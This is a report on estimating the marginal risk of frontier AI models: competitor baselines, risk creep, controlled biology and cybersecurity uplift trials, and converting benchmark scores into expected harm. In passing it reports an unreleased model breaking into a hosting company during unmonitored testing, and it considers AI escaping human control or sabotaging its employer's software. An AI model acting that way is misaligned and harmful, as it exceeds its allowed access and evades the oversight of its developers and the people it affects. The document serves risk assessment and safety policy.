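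Anthropic extends the argument from single safeguards to whole companies. If a careful developer paused development to improve its safety measures while others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace of AI development. The careful developer would also lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. The world might then be more dangerous than if that developer had continued.

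Williams and colleagues accept that the basic reasoning is intuitive. It is also correct in the simplest case, where the competitor's model is equivalent, every would-be criminal knows about it, and switching takes no money or effort. They question how often those conditions hold.

### Why the comparison often fails

A company that wants to use a competitor baseline has to show that the competitor's model is as capable as its own and has weaker safeguards, and that relaxing its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase total risk. Williams and colleagues doubt that companies can show any of this reliably.

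Developers find it hard to assess even their own models' capabilities. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections before it had determined whether the model needed them. Assessing a competitor's model is harder because a developer may have to rely on published test results, which may be inflated or come from different methods. If it overestimates the competitor's model, it will underestimate the marginal risk of its own.

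Safeguards are even less visible. Companies keep some of them secret, and an outsider cannot learn everything a developer did before release by questioning its model. An analyst who misses a competitor's safeguards will overestimate the danger of its model. This again makes relaxing one's own safeguards look harmless, and competitive pressure encourages both mistakes.

Even a correct comparison may not justify weaker safeguards. Williams and colleagues list three conditions that would have to hold for the risk of misuse to stay the same:

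- **Awareness.** Criminals have to know that the competitor's model will help them. Some may use a famous model because they have never heard of the more dangerous one.
- **Easy switching.** Moving to another model has to take little effort. An open-weight model may need hardware and technical skill that a chatbot on a website does not.
- **No benefit from combining models.** Two models with different strengths may help a criminal more than either would alone. One might write better software while the other is better at deceiving victims.

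They consider the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely to hold. These are judgments, since they did not measure displacement, meaning how many blocked users would move to another model or tool. They concede that switching costs are probably low in most cases, so the competitor argument may still hold for determined attackers with technical skills. It is weaker for impulsive or unskilled attackers.

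It fails more clearly for accidents. Suppose two companies each handle 100 million health conversations a year. One has good safeguards and seriously harms a user in one conversation in five million, or 20 people a year. The other has poor safeguards and seriously harms a user in one conversation in a million, or 100 people a year. If the first company lowers its standard to match the second, the total rises from 120 people to 200. Patients do not switch chatbots to get worse advice, so the first company's safeguards were preventing harm that would not have happened elsewhere.

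Williams and colleagues give the example of a model with a 1% chance of escaping human control. A second model with the same risk could roughly double the chance of an escape, and systems that escaped might make each other more dangerous.

The comparison can also lower standards over time. If companies measure themselves against the least careful developer, one company that lowers its standards can give all the others a reason to lower theirs. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the other developer limits this decline but doesn't prevent it, because a company with excellent safeguards could still weaken them until they were only slightly better than terrible ones. Williams and colleagues observe that an aircraft manufacturer would struggle to persuade a regulator that it needed less safety because a competitor had killed more people.

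### Risk creep

Standards can slip even without a defector. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include the six companies above, warned in *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) that many small increases in risk can add up to a large one, a problem known as risk creep.

Suppose that a certain kind of misuse would cause $50 million of expected annual harm under a fixed baseline, and that each new release raises the harm by 8% over the level left by the last. After *n* releases, the expected annual harm is

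*$50 million × 1.08ⁿ*

If each release raises the risk by 8%, a risk of $50 million a year grows to about $108 million after ten releases, an increase of 116%. Yet every developer can truthfully report that its model raised the risk by only 8%. The dollar increases also grow, from $4 million a year for the first release to $8 million for the tenth, because each is 8% of a larger total.

The 8% is only an assumption. Some releases may add nothing, and better defences may reduce the total. But a rule that limits the increase from each release can't prevent risk creep. Under a 10% limit, a company could not release a model that raised the harm by 50%, but it could reach the same level through five releases that each added about 8.5%.

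Growth is also faster when there are more developers. One company that makes two releases a year would take five years to make ten. Five such companies would make ten in one year, each comparing its new model with the most dangerous one available.

Small steps are also hard to detect. Suppose a new model raises people's success rate at a harmful task from 25% to 27%, a relative increase of 8%. A standard experiment would need about 7,500 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If ten 8% increases in a row raised the rate to 54%, comparing the last model with the original baseline would take only about 40 people per group. Developers who compared each model only with the previous one could find no significant increase in any of the ten comparisons, even though the success rate had more than doubled.

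Raman and colleagues therefore recommend that developers treat small increases as a reason to test more widely, but not treat every detectable increase as intolerable. They also recommend setting limits with a margin of safety, especially for open-weight models. For example, they suggest setting a capability limit halfway to the level of a human expert, because outsiders may make the model more capable after release.

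A fixed baseline prevents risk creep from going unnoticed, but the Frontier Model Forum argues that developers who hold themselves to one may be unable to continue if others proceed with weaker safeguards. It adds that threats change for reasons unrelated to AI. Analysts can account for those changes by fixing only the AI models in the baseline and updating everything else, such as the number of criminals and the quality of defences. Competition affects what a company should do about the risk, but it is no reason to stop measuring how much the risk has grown.

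### Shared recklessness

Some critics object more broadly that marginal risk lets every developer excuse dangerous behaviour by pointing to the others. A laboratory with poor containment is not acceptable just because another is equally careless, and the critics see no reason to judge AI companies differently.

If each developer measures its marginal risk against a baseline that includes the other developers, their reports can leave out most of the total risk. Suppose three developers each have an independent 80% chance of causing the same disaster. The chance that none of them causes it is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%, so the total risk is 99.2%. If one developer left, the risk would still be 96%, so each can report a marginal risk of just 3.2 percentage points. The three reports add up to 9.6 points, almost 90 points less than the total risk.

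The gap is small when the individual risks are small. If each developer had a 1% chance of causing the disaster, the total would be 2.97%, and each would report 0.98 points, so the reports would add up to nearly the whole risk. But shared causes can make the gap even larger. If all three used the same training method, and that method had an 80% chance of containing a disastrous flaw, the total risk would be 80% with or without any one of them, so each developer would report a marginal risk of zero.

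These subtractions are all correct, but they answer different questions. A marginal risk of 3.2 points is the right answer for a developer asking what would happen if it alone stopped. It is a poor answer to whether all three should be allowed to continue. If one developer made its system safer and cut its chance of causing a disaster from 80% to 10%, the total risk would fall only to 96.4%. If all three did so, it would fall to 27.1%. A government or an industry agreement could bring about that larger reduction, but it would not appear in any one company's estimate.

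Williams and colleagues describe a worker who was exposed to asbestos at five mines, where exposure at any two would have been enough to cause his cancer. Each mine could argue that he would have become ill even without its asbestos, but courts in some jurisdictions would hold all five liable. Williams and colleagues think AI companies could face similar liability, though they do not offer a full legal analysis.

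Defenders of the companies reply that a developer can change what the others do. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, argues that the chance of disaster depends on how developers build AI and how societies govern it, and is not fixed like the odds of a dice roll. Amodei adds that this matters greatly when many actors can build powerful AI. On this view, a careful developer may reduce the total risk through its research, its example and its influence on policy.

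We can test the reply with the same numbers. Suppose the third developer is much safer than the others and has only a 20% chance of causing a disaster. The total risk is 96.8% with all three developers and 96% without the safe one, so its presence adds 0.8 points if it has no effect on the others. But if the other two would each have an 83% chance instead of 80% without its influence, the total without it would be 97.1%, and its presence would reduce the risk. If the third developer were as dangerous as the others, its presence would reduce the risk only if their chances would each rise above 91% without it.

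A safe developer's influence can also increase the risk. Suppose its competition makes the other two hurry, and their chances would each be 75% without it. The total without it would then be 93.75%, so its presence would add about 3 points. The defenders' reply depends on how one company affects the others, which nobody has measured well. A company that relies on this reply should present evidence of its influence rather than assume the influence is good.

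Anthropic defines a marginal risk analysis as one that takes account of the "risks unavoidably posed by other AI systems". Those risks may be unavoidable for one company, but a government, or several companies acting together, might be able to prevent them. A marginal-risk estimate that treats competitors' behaviour as fixed can therefore guide the company's own choices, though a regulator should not take it as evidence that the behaviour can't change.

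A company can also choose to be more cautious than a competitor baseline requires. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported on November 30 that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up. If competitors pause too, that will support the claim that a careful company can influence the rest, but their using the time to overtake Anthropic would support its earlier warning about stopping alone.

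### When there is no pre-AI baseline

Fraud and computer break-ins existed before AI, but in a world without AI, the expected harm from misaligned AI systems, meaning ones that pursue goals their developers did not intend, is zero. The Frontier Model Forum notes that dangerous autonomous behaviour by AI has no historical precedent, unlike cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction.

When the baseline risk is zero, the marginal risk equals the absolute risk. Measuring marginal risk then loses its main advantage, because there are no baseline losses to cancel out. The analyst has to estimate the whole risk, including the chance of events that have never happened.

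A current baseline would avoid the zero only by assuming that other companies' systems might also be misaligned. The more dangerous those systems were, the smaller each one's marginal risk would look, as in the example of the three developers. A fixed baseline is therefore essential for this kind of harm, even though the resulting estimate is much less certain.

Constantin reported a recent case in which an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during testing. The relevant baseline for this incident was no break-in, because no human attacker was directing the model and the break-in would not have happened if OpenAI hadn't been testing it. The older comparison, with human hackers who also attack such companies, therefore helps little here. OpenAI had not been monitoring the model because it had underestimated what the model could do.

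Some kinds of misaligned behaviour have partial precedents. An AI agent that sabotages its employer's software resembles a disloyal employee, and if the agent replaced a human worker, the rate of human sabotage is a fair baseline for that job. That rate would be a poor baseline for thousands of copies of an agent that all share the same flaw.

### Reporting two baselines

Alaga and Chen recommend that developers state whether they use a pre-AI or a post-AI baseline, disclose more about the factors that affect risk, and prepare to reduce the total risk before it becomes unacceptable. A developer can go further by reporting a fixed and a current baseline side by side. For the tenth release in the example of risk creep, the report would look like this:

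| | Fixed baseline: best models of 2023 | Current baseline: all models now available except the new one |
|---|---|---|
| Expected annual harm under the baseline | $50 million | $100 million |
| Expected annual harm with the new model | $108 million | $108 million |
| Marginal risk | $58 million (116%) | $8 million (8%) |

The $8 million is the harm the developer could prevent by withholding the model while everyone else carried on as before. The developer should use this figure to decide whether to spend $10 million a year on a safeguard that other companies won't copy. The $58 million is the harm added by all the models released since 2023, and no single developer could prevent all of it. A regulator needs this figure to decide whether the whole industry requires stronger safeguards.

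The two figures are comparable only if the developer uses the same context, unit of harm and the same assumptions about everything except the models. The developer should name the models in each baseline and state whether it assumes their safeguards work. If it assumes criminals can easily bypass a competitor's filters, it will estimate a higher current baseline and therefore a smaller marginal risk for its own model.

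The developer should also keep the same fixed date from one report to the next. If it must change the date, perhaps because nobody can run the old models any more, it can report both the old and new fixed baselines for one release. Readers can then connect the two series, as economists do when they change the base year of a price index. Without that overlap, moving the fixed baseline from 2023 to 2026 would drop three years of added risk from the report.

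## Measuring added ability in controlled trials

Once an analyst has chosen a baseline, the most direct way to measure how much an AI system adds is to have some people work under baseline conditions, give others the system as well, and compare the results. Researchers call this an uplift trial, and it is structured like a drug trial. Most of the trials described here concern biology, where there are almost no past attacks to learn from.

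### How a trial works

In the summer of 2025 Active Site, a research nonprofit, ran the largest public trial of whether AI helps beginners with laboratory biology. The 153 participants spent eight weeks working with a harmless virus on tasks that resemble the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*).

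A trial needs participants who represent the people the analyst is worried about. Active Site advertised around Boston for adults with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques, and most of those who joined were undergraduates. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 of them to a group with AI and 76 to a group without it. If people had chosen their own group, the AI users might have been more curious or better with computers, and nobody could have separated those advantages from the effect of the AI.

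The control condition is the baseline for measuring added ability. Active Site's control group could use search engines, YouTube, textbooks and scientific papers, but the researchers blocked every AI tool, including the AI summaries that search engines now show. The other group had the same internet access plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The trial therefore measured how much the models added to what people could do with today's internet and no AI tools.

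Researchers also have to decide whether to test models with or without their safeguards. Active Site used versions without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests, so its results apply to someone who has got around the filters or has an equally capable open-weight model. With the filters on, a poor result might have shown only that the models refused to help.

Before random assignment, all participants took a four-hour course on using AI, so the groups differed in their access to AI rather than in their training.

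The researchers set five tasks, each with a measurable definition of success. The main outcome was completing three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing the virus. Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions, and could try as often as they liked.

Participants inevitably know whether they are using a chatbot, but researchers can keep this from the people who judge the results. At Active Site, two couriers collected and mixed the samples from both groups, so the assessors did not know whose work they were measuring.

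Hong and colleagues pre-registered their trial, meaning they filed their main outcome and method of analysis before the work began. This stops researchers from trying many outcomes and reporting the most striking one. The team later lowered the target for producing the virus because the supplies they provided made the original target unrealistic, but they did so before they learned who was in which group.

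In their main analysis, Hong and colleagues counted all participants in the group they started in. Twenty-five people left early or missed too many sessions, and they were counted as not completing the tasks. Leaving them out could have biased the comparison, for example if struggling participants were more likely to give up without AI.

### What happened in the laboratory

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, the trial's main outcome, compared with five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). If AI made no difference, the AI group would have at least four of those nine successes about 76% of the time, so the result doesn't suggest that AI helped.

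The separate tasks look a little better for AI:

| Task | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Handling small volumes of liquid | 78% | 82% |
| Growing human cells (core) | 55% | 69% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 18% | 16% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 12% | 18% |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

None of these differences is statistically significant, although the one for growing cells comes close. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, 80% of the AI group succeeded at growing cells, compared with 63% of the control group, a difference that is significant at the 5% level. But Hong and colleagues tested four tasks separately without adjusting for this. If four independent tests each have a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one is about 19%. The result is more believable because the AI group also succeeded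 at this task about six days sooner.

Hong and colleagues then divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps. The AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them, all except the final step of assembling DNA. Because the steps are not independent, this is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be. Anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has already passed the first four, so a few capable people can put their group ahead on many steps at once.

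The researchers combined data from all five tasks in a statistical model that allowed for differences in participants' skill. They estimated that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% chance that the true figure lies between 0.74 and 2.62. For completing all three core tasks, the estimate was 1.32, with a range from 0.69 to 2.35. The estimated probability that AI helped at all was 86% for a typical task and 78% for the core tasks.

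The researchers chose this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than a pre-registered one, but it is still the best available summary of how mid-2025 models affected beginners' performance in a laboratory. The models probably helped a little and are unlikely to have tripled anyone's chances of success.

### How many people a trial needs

Hong and colleagues had planned for much higher success rates. Their pilot simulations suggested 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, and about 75 people per group would have been enough to detect a gap that wide. In a companion survey, biology experts and people with a record of accurate forecasting predicted 12% and 27%. The tasks were much harder than almost anyone expected, and few participants in either group succeeded. Active Site acknowledges that one or two lucky participants could change the result, and two more successes in the AI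 group would have put it ahead.

Suppose a share *p*₀ of the control group succeeds and a share *p*₁ of the AI group does. Researchers usually want a 5% significance level, which limits false alarms, and 80% power, which is the chance of detecting an effect that is really there. The number of people they need in each group is roughly

*n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] ÷ (p₁ − p₀)²*

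The 1.96 comes from the significance level (for a test that looks for both help and harm) and the 0.84 from the power. With a control rate of 6.6% and a rise of 15 percentage points, the top of the fraction is about 1.81 and the bottom is 0.0225, so each group needs about 80 people. Smaller effects need many more:

| Success rate with AI, if 6.6% succeed without it | Rise | People needed per group |
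|---|---|---|
| 21.6% | 15 points | 80 |
| 15% | 8.4 points | 210 |
| 13.2% (double) | 6.6 points | 320 |
| 8.7% (the pooled estimate of 1.32) | 2.1 points | 2,500 |

Active Site's groups were almost large enough to detect a 15-point rise. Detecting the smaller effect that its pooled analysis suggests would take about 5,000 people, more than thirty times as many as took part.

A null result does not prove that AI has no effect. On the trial's main outcome, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the success rate with AI to the rate without it runs from 0.24 to 2.62. If the true rate without AI is 6.6%, the data are compatible with AI cutting it to less than 2% or raising it to about 17%. The trial is therefore good evidence against a rise of 15 points, which falls outside the interval, but poor evidence against a doubling, which falls inside it.

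When a trial reports "no significant difference", the estimate of marginal risk should still include the estimated change in success rate and its range, because entering zero discards what the trial found. Applied to a control rate of 6.6%, the pooled estimate implies a rise of about 2 percentage points, with a range from a fall of 2 points to a rise of 9.

Researchers can learn more from the same number of people by measuring steps that many participants complete. If AI made people 1.25 times as likely to succeed, a trial would need about 190 people per group to detect the improvement on a task like growing cells, which 55% of the control group managed. It would need almost 4,000 per group to detect it on the full set of core tasks. But an attacker has to finish the whole sequence, and AI that helps people start a task may not help them finish it.

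Smaller trials are harder still to interpret. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, had ten Los Alamos National Laboratory employees with no laboratory experience attempt a common three-day procedure with bacteria. Five had ChatGPT o1 and the internet, and five had only the internet. Three people with AI finished on the first attempt, compared with one person without it. Even if AI made no difference, the AI group would be at least that far ahead by chance about a quarter of the time.

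The apparent threefold uplift also depends on which outcome one counts. After a second attempt, four people with AI and three without it had finished, a ratio of 1.3. A chemical test then confirmed the intended product for three of the four and two of the three, a ratio of 1.5. Staff also helped participants who got stuck, so the success rates are weak evidence of what people could do alone.

Romero-Severson and colleagues conclude that researchers should stop pursuing statistical power and instead describe in detail how people use AI. They saw an earlier version of ChatGPT that worked with video and voice repeatedly tell volunteers to press a red button on equipment that didn't have one. Developers can use such observations to find where AI helps or misleads people. But estimating marginal risk also requires knowing the size of the effect, and ten people are too few to measure it.

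### Larger effects on a computer

Another trial with models from the same period found a much larger effect. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), a study from the AI company Scale AI and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, tested novices on biology questions and programming tasks instead of laboratory work. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87).

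The 4.16 is a ratio of odds (successes divided by failures), so it is not directly comparable with Active Site's 1.42, which is a ratio of success rates. Accuracy in the computer-based study rose from about 5% to just over 17%, roughly a 3.5-fold increase, which is still far larger than the increase in the laboratory.

The tasks probably explain most of the difference. A chatbot can answer a written question by itself, so the user only has to copy the answer, but it can't do physical lab work such as pipetting. Better models can't explain the difference, because participants in both trials used models such as OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. On one set of molecular biology questions, the models alone scored 49%, while novices using them scored 25%. Many participants would have done better by trusting the models more.

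AI did not help on one of the eight sets of tasks, a long virology problem on which novices scored 53% with AI and 58% without it. Zhang and colleagues suspect that this was because they had given everyone the scientific paper that the problem was about. If so, AI would have helped mostly by finding the right paper, which both groups already had.

The design was also weaker than Active Site's. Ten people without a science background answered the written questions, alternating between working with and without AI. Another 47 people with science and programming skills mostly did one long task each. Ten people can answer enough questions to produce a narrow interval, but other people might use AI quite differently. Zhang and colleagues report that novices with AI beat experts on three of the four benchmarks that allowed a comparison. However, the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question,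 while the novices had ample time.

An analyst should therefore use the computer-based study for the steps of an attack that need knowledge and the laboratory trial for those that need practical skill. Applying the larger figure to the whole attack would greatly overestimate the risk.

### Trials with experts

The participants in these trials were beginners, but someone with a doctorate in biology starts much closer to being able to do harm. Anthropic tested people with this training for its April 2026 system card on Claude Mythos Preview. A system card is a report on a model's abilities and safety tests that a company publishes with the model.

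One trial compared Mythos Preview without its safeguards to the company's previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, and to internet access alone. Biologists without weapons experience had 16 hours to write a complete plan for a difficult but published virology procedure. Graders checked each plan for 18 critical failures, any one of which would make the procedure fail. The twelve people using Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, while the ten using Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6. The Mythos Preview group also did significantly better than the six people who had only the internet.

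Anthropic had decided that an average below 1.8 would be a notable result, and no group's average was close to that. The best plan had two critical failures. Five plans that the model produced without human help averaged 4.0, slightly better than the average for biologists using the model, so the biologists seem to have contributed very little.

One comparison in the card shows how noisy these small trials are. In an earlier trial, people using Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 critical failures, one fewer than people using its successor, Opus 4.6. The difference probably reflects chance and scheduling rather than a worse model, since each group had only ten people and those using Opus 4.5 could spread their 16 hours over four days instead of three. If these factors can produce a gap of one failure, the gap of 2.3 between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview is also uncertain.

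In a second study, ten biologists used Mythos Preview to plan a catastrophic biological scenario. Graders found serious gaps in even the best plans. All ten biologists had the model, so the study shows what people could do with it but not how much it added to their ability.

Later in the year, Anthropic relied more on exercises in which everyone had AI. For its June 2026 card on Claude Mythos 5, it asked teams to solve a defensive problem in plant disease. Teams of general biologists outperformed teams with specialists in the field, and graders judged that two people had done the equivalent of 40 to 95 working days in two days. Anthropic called this some of its strongest evidence that the model could replace scarce expertise, but added that it could not test in a laboratory whether the model's biological designs worked.

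Anthropic reported another such exercise in the second half of 2026, in its card on Claude Mythos 5.1. This time the two teams with specialists scored slightly higher than the three without, although the best of those three beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. With so few teams, one unusually good team can reverse the order. Seven of the nine participants who gave a rating said the task would have been impossible without the model, but this is untested because no team tried it without the model.

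The same card relies heavily on experts' ratings of how much the model helped, on a scale from 0 (no more than a textbook or simple web search) to 4 (comparable to a world-leading expert). The biologists' median rating was 2. Of three chemistry experts, two found the model comparable to a knowledgeable specialist and the third gave it 0. An outside assessment, *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, agrees with Anthropic that the model probably does not reach the company's higher threshold for chemical and biological risk. But it points out that the human evaluations may have involved fewer than ten experts, and it criticises Anthropic for not having outsiders check the conclusion.

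Ratings are quick to collect, and experts can notice dangers that a fixed scoring sheet would miss. But ratings don't replace a control group, because an expert who says a model saved weeks of work is guessing how long the work would have taken without it.

### A controlled study outside biology

Researchers can run the same kind of comparison much more cheaply when the work is done on a computer. *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (2026) tested whether Copilot, an AI coding assistant, helped developers write programs that use security features. On the harder of two tasks, 10 of 22 people produced working code without Copilot and 20 of 22 did with it. The average time fell from 62 minutes to 23. A small study can be convincing when the effect is this large. By the formula above, about 13 people per group would be enough to detect such a difference in success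 rates.

Everyone completed the easier task with or without Copilot, but people with Copilot took 14 minutes on average instead of 26. A study that recorded only success would have found no uplift. Romero-Severson and colleagues warn about the same problem in biology, where they found their own task too easy to reveal much. The benefit of AI is hidden when almost everyone or almost nobody can do the task.

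The coding study measured developers doing legitimate work, and a program that works is not necessarily secure. The study shows that AI can make security programming much faster, but an analyst can't use its figures as a measure of how much AI helps criminals.

*Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) comes closer to studying attackers but has no proper control group. One person with no hacking experience used an AI tool on five challenges from a hacking contest and solved four. The researchers compared this novice with the contest's entrants and showed that a beginner with AI can keep up with them on some challenges. The study doesn't show how this person, who had a background in systems engineering, would have done without AI.

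Uplift trials may also become less important for some cyberattacks. In AISI's tests, the strongest models broke into a realistic network with no human help. When a user only has to start the model and wait, testing the model alone shows most of what the user could do with it.

### Why there are so few trials

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) lists a controlled trial of added ability for only one of seven AI developers, Anthropic. That trial compared groups of eight to ten people over at most two days.

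Money is one reason, but perhaps not the main one. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, according to a post by Luca Righetti, who helped run it, for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. One widely used set of biology test questions cost $2.9 million to create, and another about $0.4 million. Most of a trial's cost is fixed, so testing an extra model adds little once the participants are there. Righetti thinks finding people who can organise the work is harder than finding the money. The Active Site trial took four people more than a year.

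Trials are also slow compared with AI development. Companies usually have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. Righetti counts four frontier models released during the Active Site trial. The researchers gave participants GPT-5 about two weeks before the end and Claude Opus 4.1 only in the final week, so the result reflects a changing mix of models.

The Active Site trial is now out of date as a guide to the best models. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* stated that Claude Fable 5 could give a malicious actor significant uplift in biology, meaning abilities the person could not find elsewhere. Anthropic based that judgment on its capability assessments, and repeating the trial with current models would be a valuable check on it.

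Participants may also use AI badly. In the Active Site trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture, although a model could have identified problems from photographs of their cells. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Between weeks two and eight, the AI group became less convinced that AI was helping, while the group without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

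Hong and colleagues offer two explanations. The models may be less useful for practical work than their test scores suggest, or the participants may not have known how to use them well. If the second is right, the trial underestimates what a determined attacker could achieve after months of practice. But participants who used the models more did no better at growing cells, so practice alone may not be enough.

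Ethical limits make the tasks less realistic. Researchers can't ask volunteers to make a dangerous virus, so Active Site used a harmless one and had safety officers watch the participants. It also supplied a fully equipped laboratory and all the materials, which a real attacker would have to find without attracting attention. These easier conditions make everyone's success rate too high, but they could make the measured uplift either too high or too low, because AI might also help with the parts that the trial left out.

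Finally, novices are convenient participants but may not be the most dangerous users. Suppose 1,000 novices attempt an attack and AI raises each one's chance of success from zero to 0.01%. That adds 0.1 expected successful attacks. If five experts also try, and AI raises each one's chance from 10% to 15%, that adds 0.25. Most of the added risk would then come from the experts, and a trial on novices alone would miss it.

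Trials with experts are harder to run because experts are scarce and range from recent graduates to professors with twenty years of experience, so small random groups may be badly unbalanced. Researchers can reduce this problem by having each expert do one task with AI and a similar one without it, in random order, so that each expert serves as their own control. Righetti adds that researchers would struggle to define success when the task is to invent something new, and that such work needs stricter oversight.

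### Regular trials to calibrate quicker tests

Righetti proposes that companies run a full trial about every six months, since he does not think they can run one for every model. They would use it to check the quicker benchmark tests that they can run on each model in between.

As an invented example, suppose a trial includes two models. One scores 60 on a quick test and raises people's success rate by 3 percentage points, while the other scores 75 and raises it by 8 points. If a model released two months later scores 70, its developer can estimate that it would add about 6 points. A model that scores 95 is outside the range the trial covered, so the developer should not assume that the same pattern continues. This is why the trials have to be repeated as models improve. Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend a similar approach, in which researchers design the quick tests around the exact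 points where a large trial shows that AI helps people.

The calibration can only be as precise as the trial it is based on. With about 80 people per group and a control rate near 6.6%, a trial can reliably detect a rise of 15 percentage points, which is Righetti's example of a result that would matter for policy. It can't reliably distinguish a rise of 3 points from one of 8. A trial of this size every six months would therefore detect large effects, but measuring smaller ones would take more people or tasks with higher success rates. Righetti also suggests a continuous trial, with researchers recruiting new participants as companies release new models.

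Models are also approaching the maximum score on the quick tests. Righetti notes that models now outperform experts on most biology benchmarks, and a test can't predict which new models will help people more if they all get nearly full marks.

The proposal also assumes that a company can correct a mistake. If a trial in June shows that a closed model released in March is more dangerous than its benchmark scores implied, the company can strengthen its safeguards, provided it has prepared them in advance. Righetti accepts that a few months of higher risk may be tolerable if misuse is unlikely in the meantime. For an open-weight model near a dangerous level of ability, the company would have to run the trial before release.

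## Turning capability scores into expected harm

Developers rarely have time to run a trial before releasing a model, but they usually have benchmark scores, which don't measure harm. A developer may know that a model solves 60% of a set of hacking puzzles without knowing how many more businesses criminals will extort or how much money they will take.

Murray and colleagues at SaferAI published one of the most detailed methods for making this conversion in December 2025. It has six steps:

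1. Choose scenarios that represent the wider risk.
2. Divide each scenario into factors that experts can estimate.
3. Estimate each factor for a world without useful AI.
4. Choose key risk indicators, which are measurable signs of what a model can do, such as benchmark scores.
5. Estimate how each factor changes as the indicators rise.
6. Combine the estimates into a range for the expected annual harm.

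### The four factors

In each misuse scenario, the expected annual harm is the product of four factors:

*expected annual harm = actors × attempts per actor × chance of success × harm per success*

Suppose, with invented figures, that 200 criminals each try to extort money from small businesses five times a year. They succeed 2% of the time, and each success costs the victim $100,000. That makes 1,000 attempts, 20 successes and $2.0 million of expected harm a year. Now suppose an AI system draws more people into this crime and makes each of them a little faster, more successful and more damaging.

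| Factor | Baseline | With AI | Multiplier | Share of the growth | Harm avoided if this factor alone returned to its baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actors | 200 | 260 | 1.30 | 28% | $1.19 million |
| Attempts per actor | 5 | 6 | 1.20 | 19% | $0.86 million |
| Chance of success | 2% | 3% | 1.50 | 43% | $1.72 million |
| Harm per success | $100,000 | $110,000 | 1.10 | 10% | $0.47 million |
| Expected annual harm | $2.0 million | $5.15 million | 2.57 | 100% | |

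The marginal risk is about $3.15 million a year. No factor rose by more than 50%, but the total rose by 157% because the increases multiply. An analyst who looked only at the success rate, which most uplift trials measure, would have expected total harm to reach $3.0 million a year.

The amount of added harm attributed to each factor depends on the order in which the analyst changes the factors. Changing the success rate first raises the harm from $2.0 million to $3.0 million, so the better success rate seems to account for $1.0 million. Changing it last, after the other three factors, makes it seem to account for $1.72 million, and neither order is more correct than the other.

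Logarithms solve this problem. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms of its factors, and a sum is the same in any order. Each factor's share of the growth is therefore

*share = ln(multiplier for the factor) ÷ ln(multiplier for the total)*

For the chance of success, this is 0.405 ÷ 0.945, or 43%. Murray and colleagues get the same formula using Shapley values, a game theory technique that averages a factor's contribution over every possible order of the factors.

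A safeguard that brought the success rate back to 2% and changed nothing else would prevent $1.72 million of harm, or 55% of the marginal risk, so the 43% is not the share of the added harm that a safeguard could remove. The figures in the last column add up to about $4.2 million, which is more than the whole marginal risk, because harm that more than one safeguard would prevent is counted under each of them.

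### Estimating the baseline

For cybercrime, SaferAI defined the baseline as a world in which criminals either have no AI or have AI too weak to solve the easiest benchmark task in the study. The team took its figures from police forces, government agencies, security companies and the specialist press. Most of the figures covered the previous two or three years, before criminals had widely adopted AI. In May 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o still solved only 12.5% of the tasks in one of the benchmarks the team later used.

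An outside expert reviewed each baseline. To check that one reviewer was paying attention, Murray and colleagues falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent him, along with the reasons for them. He objected to all three. This is encouraging, but the check involved only one reviewer, and his spotting planted errors doesn't show that the other nine probabilities were right. The team also acknowledges that a reviewer who sees a finished estimate may stay too close to it.

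### Linking benchmark tasks to the factors

SaferAI chose benchmarks as its key risk indicators because they are cheaper and faster than uplift trials or red-teaming. It wanted benchmarks that researchers respected, that resembled real attacks, that the best models were still far from completing, and whose tasks it could rank by difficulty.

The team chose two of about two dozen benchmarks. Cybench has 40 puzzles from hacking contests, and BountyBench has 40 real software vulnerabilities from programmes that pay people to report them. The team matched each factor to whichever benchmark seemed more relevant. Neither benchmark tests how well a model deceives people, so the phishing estimates depend on guessing a model's persuasive ability from its technical ability.

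The ranking lets a single task represent a model's overall ability. For Cybench, the researchers ranked tasks by how long the fastest human team took to solve them. BountyBench had no reliable measure of difficulty, so the researchers had an AI model rank the tasks and asked an expert to check some of them. But a model may solve a hard task and fail an easier one, in which case the analyst has to approximate.

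Experts then estimate each factor for criminals with full access to a model, supposing that a given task is the hardest one the model can solve more than nine times out of ten. They repeat this for about five tasks of increasing difficulty, and the estimates for each factor form a curve.

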